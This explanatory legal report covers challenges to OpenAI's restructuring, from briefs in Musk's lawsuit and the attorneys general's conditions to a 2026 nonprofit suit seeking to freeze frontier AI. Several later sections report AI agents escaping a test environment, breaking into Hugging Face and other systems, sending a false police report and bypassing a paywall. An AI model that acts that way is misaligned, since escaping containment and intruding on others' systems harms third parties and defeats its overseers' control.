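OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. It told Goldman that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that PBCs were common in the industry, citing xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". Nobody had claimed that the nonprofit would close, and the response did not address the former employees' main complaint, which was the nonprofit's loss of control.

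### Why the judge refused the third brief

Gonzalez Rogers (2025) addressed the former employees' request in a footnote to her 1 May *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She wrote that their brief contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she had to resolve. In the same footnote, she refused to consider three documents that OpenAI had submitted from Musk's earlier state lawsuit because they did not help her either.

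The difference in how she treated this brief and Encode's is better explained by the kind of motion before her than by consent, which OpenAI and Microsoft had refused for both briefs. She was now deciding a motion to dismiss, for which a court takes the alleged facts as true. Musk's complaint already alleged that OpenAI had broken its promises, so testimony that it had done so could not affect the ruling. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who served as the former employees' local counsel, wrote on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that the court was only asking whether the plaintiffs had "plausibly alleged something legally actionable". She let five of Musk's claims proceed on that basis, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*.

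A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction has to weigh evidence and consider the public interest, so Encode's arguments were relevant. If the former employees had filed in January, they could have used their experience to argue that nonprofit control mattered to the public, but they filed in April, after the judge had denied the injunction.

The difference was partly that Encode offered argument and the former employees offered facts, as some observers thought. But Encode's brief was also full of facts, such as poll results and Altman's text message, which came from published sources that the judge could easily check. The former employees described meetings, memos and promises from their own experience, and Markov accused a defendant of lying. OpenAI could not cross-examine them on claims made in a brief. Parties usually introduce such evidence by submitting a witness's sworn statement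 or calling the witness at trial.

An outsider with first-hand knowledge would therefore do better to approach a party's lawyers than to file a brief. An outsider who only has an argument can help if it bears on a question the judge is about to decide. Jennings helped in another way, by offering news of a government review that might overlap with the case. None of these outsiders could add a claim or make the judge rule on OpenAI's duties to the public if Musk's claims did not require it.

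### Whether the accepted briefs made a difference

The injunction order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows no clear sign that Gonzalez Rogers used either brief. In discussing the public interest, she relied on OpenAI's incorporation papers and on an argument she credited to the plaintiffs. She did not mention safety there, or compare a public benefit corporation's duties with a nonprofit's. She also took her view of the irreparable harm from the plaintiffs.

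The judge offered an early trial partly because of "the public interest at stake", which is close to what Encode wanted her to recognise. But Musk's lawyers had also argued that the conversion would harm the public, and judges don't have to cite everything they read, so nobody can tell whether Encode's brief influenced her.

Encode probably could not have changed the result. The request failed over whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a question on which Encode had no special knowledge. The judge treated the public interest as dependent on the same question. AI safety, Encode's subject, also played little part at the trial.

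The briefs had a more visible effect in the press. Hinton's support got Encode's filing into outlets that might otherwise have ignored it. News outlets reported Markov's remarks about Altman on the day of the filing, three weeks before the judge refused the brief.

The briefs' effect on the attorneys general is harder to judge. None of them started Delaware's review, which Delaware News dates to 9 October 2024, though Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) presented Jennings's brief as disclosing it. Fortune reported that Lessig signed an open letter about the restructuring with Hinton, Russell and others less than two weeks after the former employees' filing. On 5 May, four days after the judge refused the brief, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It credited discussions with civic leaders and the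 offices of the two attorneys general. The briefs may have added to that pressure, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

None of the three filings was meant for the trial, and Musk had not appealed as of 10 August 2026. If he does, an outsider could help more than in 2024. How the statute of limitations should apply when a charity changes gradually is a legal question, and the answer would affect donors and charities that have nothing to do with AI.

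### Did safety advocates help a competitor?

OpenAI argued that Musk was suing to hobble a rival. If so, anyone who supported his motion was helping xAI, whatever they intended. Some coverage made the advocates look like Musk's allies. Gizmodo ran the headline *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, though Hinton's statement had not mentioned Musk.

Musk's conduct strengthened the objection. On 10 February 2025, about six weeks after Encode had argued that control of OpenAI should not be for sale at any price, he and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for its assets. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in the injunction order that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm. An injunction would also have restrained only OpenAI, and The Decoder reported that some of the company's funding depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year.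 Musk had started xAI as a PBC, so he was asking the court to hold OpenAI to a stricter structure than he had chosen for his own company.

OpenAI pursued its suspicions through discovery, sending a subpoena in 2025 to Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The company asked for documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and for Encode's communications with him and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, according to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #15*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoena as a standard step in litigation. He said that Encode's support for Musk and its failure to disclose its funding fully raised "legitimate questions", according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Other critics of the restructuring also received subpoenas. An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said these groups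 kept dodging the question of who was really funding them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

Calvin answered that the documents did not exist. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes him as saying of Musk, "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him." He called the subpoena an attempt to intimidate critics while Encode was working on a California AI safety bill. Encode's brief had included the usual statement that no outsider had helped pay for it, but the statement did not cover general donations, so it could not settle Kwon's question about funding. Kwon, however, did not show that Musk or any other competitor was behind Encode. The episode also showed that small groups risk demands for documents from the other side when they file a brief.

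Markov replied that the former employees' brief had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest". He told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. His job at Anthropic gave him a possible motive to side against OpenAI, though probably a weaker one than his savings gave him to support it.

The advocates have a good answer to the charge that they were acting for Musk. Encode supported only one of his four requests, on grounds that would have applied equally if another donor had sued, and neither Encode nor the former employees had an obvious stake in xAI's success. The objection that an injunction would have helped OpenAI's rivals is harder to answer, since several of them were not controlled by a nonprofit. Encode's case for an injunction despite that effect depended on how much safety OpenAI's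 nonprofit would have provided, and the events of November 2023 gave reason to doubt that it would have provided much. An outsider who cares only about the legal question can file in support of neither side, as Jennings did.

### Should a large donor have filed?

Some people in the AI safety community asked why Open Philanthropy had stayed silent. It had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, had joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The foundation therefore seemed better placed than Encode to tell the court what donors had expected.

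One argument for staying out was that this knowledge might make people from the foundation witnesses. Their testimony and records could matter at trial if the parties disputed what OpenAI had promised its donors. Filing a brief does not disqualify anyone from testifying, but a public brief supporting Musk would make it easy for OpenAI's lawyers to suggest bias. The same concern applied equally to the former employees, whose filing also gave OpenAI an early look at what they might say under oath.

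A second argument was that a foundation should wait until it can add something the parties cannot, because a busy judge who finds an outsider's first brief unhelpful is unlikely to read the next one closely. Suing would have been harder still, because a professional foundation usually has a written grant agreement, and such agreements often exclude promises made outside the document. Musk had no formal contract that contradicted his emails.

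## Who else could challenge OpenAI's restructuring, and what did they obtain?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, could challenge OpenAI's restructuring on their own authority. Musk, by contrast, could sue because he had given OpenAI money, and the safety groups that filed briefs depended on his case. In October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted about twenty conditions, some of which its critics had requested months earlier.

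### Why attorneys general have standing

A charity has no owners who can sue when its directors breach their duties. Its beneficiaries are usually too numerous and too loosely connected to it for any one of them to have a claim. The law therefore leaves enforcement mostly to the attorney general, who doesn't have to show an injury.

California's charity supervision statute covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so Attorney General Rob Bonta could review OpenAI, a Delaware corporation. An attorney general who sues can ask the court to block a transaction, remove directors or recover assets. The attorney general has ten years to sue, while Musk had three to bring his trust claim, so Bonta's office probably has until 2029 to bring a claim over the for-profit subsidiary OpenAI created in 2019.

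Nobody can make an attorney general sue, though, and an elected one has other interests to weigh. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI has several introductory clauses about the jobs and tax revenue that the company brings to the state, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters there.

### What a private person can do

Anyone can petition an attorney general. In California, a person can also apply to become a relator, someone who sues in the state's name with the attorney general's permission. The applicant submits a draft complaint and supporting facts, the proposed defendant can object, and the attorney general decides whether the suit would serve the public. A relator doesn't need standing of their own but normally pays for the case. The attorney general can take over the case or end it. Relator status is mainly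 useful when the state thinks a claim is worth bringing but doesn't want to spend its own lawyers' time on it.

California also lets a charity's directors and officers, but not its former employees, sue over a breach of trust. A shareholder needs a large holding to sue the directors of a public benefit corporation. Because of these limits, OpenAI's critics mostly wrote letters instead of suing.

### The Not For Private Gain campaign

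Not for Private Gain (2025), named after a phrase in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, was the campaign with the most detailed legal case. Its organisers sent an open letter to Bonta and Jennings in April 2025. More than 30 people and groups signed, including staff of Encode and LASST. Ten signatories had worked at OpenAI, though Fortune counted nine. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs, also signed, as did the Nobel laureates in economics Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

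Like Encode, the signatories relied on the duty that *Oberly v. Kirby* puts on a charity's directors, but they went further. They argued that the transaction would be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers, if giving up control clearly threatened OpenAI's charitable purpose. In their view, it would then be void even if directors with no personal stake had approved it. No court has ruled on this argument.

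They also told the attorneys general that OpenAI's plan threatened the officials' own power. Bonta and Jennings could enforce the nonprofit's duties, which gave them indirect power over the company it controlled. Under the plan, enforcement would have fallen to shareholders, who would be more likely to complain about too little profit than too much.

The signatories agreed with Encode that no price could make up for the nonprofit losing control of OpenAI. OpenAI had said the restructured nonprofit would fund work in health care, education and science. The signatories compared this plan to a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

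OpenAI mainly justified the restructuring by saying it needed to compete for investors and staff, who wanted ordinary shares. The signatories replied that investors had objected to the caps on their profits, and that OpenAI had not explained why meeting that objection also required removing the nonprofit's control. This was probably their best argument, because OpenAI eventually removed the caps and kept a form of nonprofit control.

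They gave the attorneys general thirteen questions to put to OpenAI and asked them to preserve six safeguards, including the profit caps, the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI OpenAI built, and a duty, enforceable by the states, to put the mission first. They also wanted the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's restructuring decision.

In a second letter, on 12 May, Not for Private Gain (2025) argued that OpenAI's promise a week earlier to keep the nonprofit in control resolved very little. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the company through an entity it owned, and the company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. As a controlling shareholder, the nonprofit could elect directors, and perhaps dismiss them, but would not run the company. A PBC's directors also have to weigh profit against public benefit no matter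 who elects them. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for favouring profit, the replacement might feel legally bound to make the same choice.

The group therefore asked for a clause in the new company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, that put the mission above all other interests. It also wanted the nonprofit to keep at least its existing powers, including the power to dismiss directors and executives. Failing that, it wanted another independent way to enforce the mission.

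### What the attorneys general accepted

Bonta's office signed its memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the result with the original plan. The table below adds the May revision to that comparison.

| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 revision | October 2025 terms |
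|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | That of a minority shareholder | "Control", with few details | Appoints all the PBC's directors and can remove them |
| Directors' duty on safety and security | Balance public benefit against profit | Same, by default | Consider only the mission |
| Nonprofit's power to halt a model's release | None | Not specified | Yes, through its safety committee |
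| State oversight of the company | Almost none | Limited | Regular meetings and notice of major changes |
| Caps on investors' profits | Not mentioned | Removed | Removed |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | No, by default | No, by default | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | A "large" shareholding | About 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell major assets or create new shares that carry votes on directors. But Not for Private Gain found in the company's certificate that other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

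The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N stock, which would end the Foundation's control. The board must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, so the state has time to go to court but no veto.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. A contract that OpenAI has not published is also supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The terms don't precisely define which decisions count as safety and security, so the extent of these powers is unclear. Lobbying, for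 example, is not explicitly covered.

The nonprofit's board and the company's board have almost the same members. Delaware and California required that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this among the commitments Jennings obtained. California's memorandum adds yearly training for directors who serve on both boards.

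The memorandum also requires members of a nonprofit board committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company to be available every quarter. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. If the Foundation gives notice of a major change, Bonta's office can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The agreement applies only to the state and OpenAI, so an advocate who thinks OpenAI has broken it would probably have to petition again.

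It is harder to judge whether the Foundation got a fair financial deal. Besides its 26% stake, it received a warrant, a right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. In return, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. OpenAI has not published enough about the warrant or the caps for outsiders to compare them. The warrant may also give the Foundation a reason to favour rapid growth when its mission calls for caution.

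The terms were much better for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan, but worse than the structure OpenAI already had. Not for Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. However, Altman's brief removal in November 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so.

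CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that some other experts and advocates wanted a charity fully independent of OpenAI. California had a precedent for this. When the health insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company in the 1990s, the state made it transfer more than $3 billion to two separate foundations. A separate foundation would have protected the money better but would have had no power over OpenAI's models.

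### How the terms have worked so far

Kolter testified at Musk's trial in May 2026 that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to model releases. He said its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that the company had not pushed back. In a September review, Not for Private Gain (2026) treated this as encouraging. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against Weissman's view, though the parts the group quoted did not include dates or reasons for the delays.

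In July 2026, OpenAI's software agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warning signs. Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had staff to help it oversee the company. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues.

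The break-in suggests that OpenAI's safeguards were poor, but it doesn't prove a breach of that rule. The rule governs what directors consider, so a state would need minutes, messages or testimony showing that profit influenced them. An attorney general can demand those records, but advocates have to rely on what OpenAI publishes or what comes out in other people's lawsuits.

OpenAI met one outstanding condition on 9 September 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second director on the Foundation's board who does not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, noted that he joined about six weeks before the deadline and that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

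### How much credit do advocates deserve?

Two members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, credited it with California Attorney General Bonta's involvement in the headline of their article, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. But Bonta said in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted a year and a half (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025), which would put its start in spring 2024, a year before Not For Private Gain's first letter. In January 2024, Public Citizen had asked him to look into OpenAI's charitable status, so advocates may have helped start the investigation, but Musk's first lawsuit came the following month and could equally have prompted it.

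OpenAI has described the advocates' influence in different ways. It credited civic leaders as well as the attorneys general for its change of plan. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told Bonta that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations "advances serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable work. When the deal was done, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Jennings's office also credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and did not mention advocates.

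The attorneys general could threaten to block the restructuring, and even a long delay would have hurt OpenAI because some of its funding had a year-end deadline. Other companies were lobbying too, including Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, which had written to Bonta in December 2024 asking him to stop the conversion.

Musk may have influenced the outcome unintentionally. In February 2025, a week after he and other investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which would have made a hostile takeover harder. The report came two months before the first letter from the Not For Private Gain campaign, which cited it in its letters. OpenAI might therefore have kept some form of nonprofit control even if no advocate had asked for it.

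The advocates have a better claim to credit for the details. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain asked for a duty to the mission in the company's certificate, a power to dismiss directors, and protection against weakening either. The October terms include all three, although the duty to put the mission first covers only safety and security. But Jennings said she had been concerned with the priority of safety and the nonprofit's control since her review began, so she and the advocates may have wanted the same things. The states would probably have bargained for some version of these terms anyway, and the advocates probably helped by showing them how much an agreement could leave out while still promising "control".

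### Who can enforce a PBC's public purpose?

Outside safety and security, OpenAI's directors have the ordinary PBC duty to balance profit, public benefit, and the interests of people the company affects. Shareholders who want to enforce that duty must together own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

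The difference would matter a lot if OpenAI went public. The valuation of the Foundation's stake in October 2025 implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, so a 2% holding would have cost about $10 billion. After a listing, a pension fund or a few wealthy advocates could easily buy enough shares to sue.

They would still have a hard case. A director satisfies the duty to balance these interests if the decision is informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. The plaintiffs would generally also need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision. In its May 2025 letter, Not for Private Gain called the duty "toothless in practice" because there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing it in the more than ten years since Delaware created public benefit corporations. A shareholder might try to enforce OpenAI's stricter rule on safety decisions,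 but no court has decided whether shareholders can.

A company can also stop being a PBC. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a PBC. LASST found in state records that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it, and CNBC reported the finding in August 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI was still citing xAI as a fellow PBC.

A company can drop its public benefit corporation (PBC) status with a shareholder vote and a state filing. In Delaware, a simple majority has generally been enough since 2020, and no regulator has to approve. A founder with enough votes can therefore remove the public purpose, and the people it was supposed to benefit may not find out. OpenAI, however, would need the Foundation's approval to change its mission and would have to notify the attorneys general first. Those protections come from its agreements with the states, not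 from PBC law, so other PBCs don't necessarily have them.

### Later challenges

Bonta and Jennings could bargain over OpenAI's structure because it began as a charity. Anthropic, which is also a Delaware PBC, and xAI began as companies, so an attorney general has no charitable assets to protect there. Anyone who objected to a change in their structure would have to rely on shareholders or on laws about corporate conduct.

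In May 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees public offerings, to vet OpenAI's filings carefully, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). They were worried about Altman's investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. State pension funds would probably have to buy OpenAI shares through pooled investments, so those conflicts of interest could affect residents' retirement savings.

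EyesOnOpenAI also wrote to the SEC, asking it to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI had disclosed the risks of nonprofit control. Aguilar and Bracy argued that a court might order OpenAI to give the Foundation more shares, because no independent appraiser had confirmed that it received fair value. Their claim that nobody independent checked the deal seems too strong, since Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent adviser to analyse it. But they have a point about public evidence, because her announcement gave no valuation and California's memorandum relies on OpenAI's representation that the terms were fair. They also reported that California had confirmed it was still investigating OpenAI.

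On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reported. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office lists claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair and deceptive business practices, and for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Neither claim is under charity law, so the suit challenges OpenAI's conduct and does not directly challenge its structure.

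Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct he challenges, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Because the Foundation is a defendant, discovery could reach its safety committee's records and show what the committee knew before the attack.

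## Can advocates ask a court to stop frontier AI development?

On 12 November 2026, four days before Bonta sued OpenAI, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing more capable AI systems. Anyone can file such a suit, but to win, the nonprofits have to show that they are entitled to sue, that the companies' work breaks a law that doesn't mention AI, and that a judge could write and enforce the order they want. Several attorneys general have asked for narrower limits on OpenAI alone, and they face fewer of these obstacles.

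### The suit and its evidence

The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI, the consumer group Public Citizen, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence, Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case. The other lawyers include Tyler Whitmer of LASST, who signed Encode's brief in Musk's lawsuit.

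Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the Hugging Face break-in and then four later incidents. Citing press reports, it alleges that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. It also alleges that Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. None of these four incidents involved Google, Meta or SpaceXSI, and a judge would have to find that each company broke the law before restraining it.

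The plaintiffs rely just as heavily on statements by the companies and their leaders. In 2015 Altman predicted that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Musk has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and in 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. A Google DeepMind paper mentioned harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Two days before the suit, Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

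These statements are useful in court because a company generally can't exclude its own words as hearsay, but they prove less than they seem to. Altman made his prediction before OpenAI existed. Amodei's figure covers every way AI's future could go badly, not just the chance that Anthropic's next model causes a disaster. Anthropic's warning about insurance comes from a filing for its stock-market listing, where companies list remote risks partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits.

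### The claim and the orders sought

The plaintiffs bring a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which Bonta also used. Besides unfair and deceptive practices, it covers "unlawful" ones, so a plaintiff can take a breach of another law and sue over it as unfair competition. Nagle, in *Just the Docs*, identifies public nuisance as the basis of the claim. According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, the plaintiffs also invoke the state's policies of promoting safe frontier AI and protecting computers from unauthorised access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

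- letting AI systems improve themselves or build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement;
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that might slip out of their developers' control.

Hacking is already illegal, and the plaintiffs can cite incidents. But no California statute bans developing AGI, so they have to persuade a judge that working towards it is itself a nuisance or an unfair practice.

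Athrappully also reports that they cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. A company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

The plaintiffs want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar each defendant from developing or deploying a system more capable than the best it had when the suit was filed. The second would bar the companies from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

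Neither order would withdraw existing models, although those models caused the incidents in the complaint. The plaintiffs respond that today's systems are "the least capable they will ever be" and already break the law. That is a reasonable argument for worrying about the next generation, but a judge might ask why the remedy shouldn't be better containment of the models that caused the harm.

### The companies' response

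Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no court filing from any defendant as of 13 November. The defence arguments below are therefore ones the companies could make under California and federal law, not positions they have taken in this case.

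Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published in September 2026 before anyone had filed, reported that the attorneys it consulted doubted anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe before it happened.

The companies might prefer a federal court, which has stricter rules on standing, but they would struggle to move the case there. The plaintiffs bring only a state-law claim, and a defendant based in the state where the suit was filed generally can't move it on the ground that the parties come from different states. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California.

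Even if the companies moved a case from state to federal court, a federal judge who found that the nonprofits lacked federal standing would have to send it back, not dismiss it. To stay in federal court, the companies would have to argue that the nonprofits had standing.

### Have the nonprofits lost money?

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf. Some lawyers used it to threaten hundreds of small businesses, including car repair shops, over minor violations and collect settlements. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which lets private parties sue only if they have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice.

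*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to take resources from planned work to deal with the dangers of the defendants' AI. EconoTimes reports this claim specifically for the Irreplaceable Education Fund. As far as their public statements show, the nonprofits have not bought a defective model or had their own computers hacked.

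Advocacy organisations have a strong precedent for their right to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy on referring patients outside its network. The California Supreme Court held that the staff time the association had spent advising doctors and dealing with the policy was a loss of money or property. An organisation can sue if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had, but money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing it doesn't count.

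The defendants can dispute the facts. They can argue that an organisation that exists to warn people about AI is doing its ordinary work when it spends money on warnings, so it has not diverted any money. The Alliance for Secure AI is the most vulnerable to this argument. Public Citizen and Heat Initiative had other missions before frontier AI became a public concern, but they need to show how the companies' practices threaten those missions. Each plaintiff also has to connect its spending to a particular illegal practice, not to general alarm about AI. The court will probably let the case continue if one plaintiff meets the test, because all four want the same orders.

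The companies can also challenge the Aetna precedent, which drew partly on federal cases that let groups sue over diverted resources. A year after that ruling, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the US Supreme Court read those cases narrowly and held that a group can't gain standing just by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. The companies could argue that California should now follow, because the voters who passed Proposition 64 declared that they wanted plaintiffs to have an injury that would satisfy the federal Constitution. That argument would probably have to wait for an appeal, since a San Francisco trial judge can't overrule the state's highest court.

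Standing is probably the easiest obstacle for the nonprofits to overcome. At the start of the case, the judge must assume the facts they allege are true, and the Aetna court required fairly little to establish standing. The same groups would find it much harder to prove in federal court or in a state without a similar precedent.

### Can a danger be a nuisance before it causes harm?

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that is injurious to health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. In the plaintiffs' press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, Platkin said the companies were causing a public nuisance "by knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk".

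His best precedent is probably the California lead paint case, in which ten cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. In 2017 an appeals court agreed that this was a public nuisance, because the companies had known of the danger to children when they advertised the paint. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The case suggests that selling a legal product can be a nuisance if the seller promotes a use it knows to be dangerous. The executives' statements could help prove what AI companies know.

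In a 1994 case, *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange*, property owners near an airport complained about jet fuel tanks that they feared might explode. A California appeals court held that fear of a future injury was not enough for a private nuisance. AI companies could argue that a disaster caused by a model nobody has built is more speculative than an explosion in an existing tank.

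The UCL lets a court restrain someone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the plaintiffs don't have to wait for the illegal act. They can also argue that the nuisance has already begun, since agents have entered other people's systems. That argument works better for hacking than for bioweapons or extinction. Proof that a company's agents break into computers would justify an order to contain them, but not necessarily an order to stop making better models. Courts have decided many suits over feared disasters, from nuclear plants to particle colliders, and plaintiffs have rarely won.

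The link between each company and the harm is another weak point. In the bioweapon scenario, a criminal would have to misuse the model, and a defendant could argue that its own model would add little to what rival models or published research already offer. The lead paint companies made a similar argument about other sources of lead and lost. But that court had evidence about houses and blood tests, whereas experts in an AI case would be estimating the effect of models that don't exist.

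California also lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in a special way, different from its effect on everyone else. Extinction would injure everyone in the same way. The plaintiffs seem to be avoiding this rule by suing under the UCL and using nuisance only to show that the companies' conduct is unlawful. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the state's supreme court similarly let a private plaintiff use the UCL to challenge cigarette sales to minors, even though the criminal law on such sales gave private people no right to sue. The companies could answer that the nuisance statute, unlike the cigarette law, expressly forbids most private suits.

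### Should a judge decide how fast AI develops?

California judges can decline to hear a case under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) if deciding it would require them to set complex economic policy that the legislature or an agency is better equipped to handle. They also can't use the UCL to ban something the legislature has specifically permitted.

The companies could point to the state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The legislature knew about catastrophic risk when it passed the law, and it chose to require disclosure rather than ban development. The companies could add that the federal government has a policy too. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks. Swenson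 reports that President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, partly to stay ahead of China, while a new Democratic majority in Congress may want to regulate them.

But a law that requires companies to publish safety plans doesn't permit them to create a nuisance. California's courts have long said that the legislature wrote the UCL broadly so that courts could deal with harmful practices it hadn't foreseen. The accord has no sanctions, so it can't replace an enforceable court order. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, said in the press release that the suit only asks the court to "apply existing law".

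The companies have the stronger argument against a complete freeze. A judge would have to weigh the benefits of future AI in medicine, business and defence against a risk that experts estimate very differently, and her order would bind the five companies but not their foreign competitors. The companies' argument is weaker against an order to stop their agents from breaking into other people's computers, because a court can issue that order without making AI policy.

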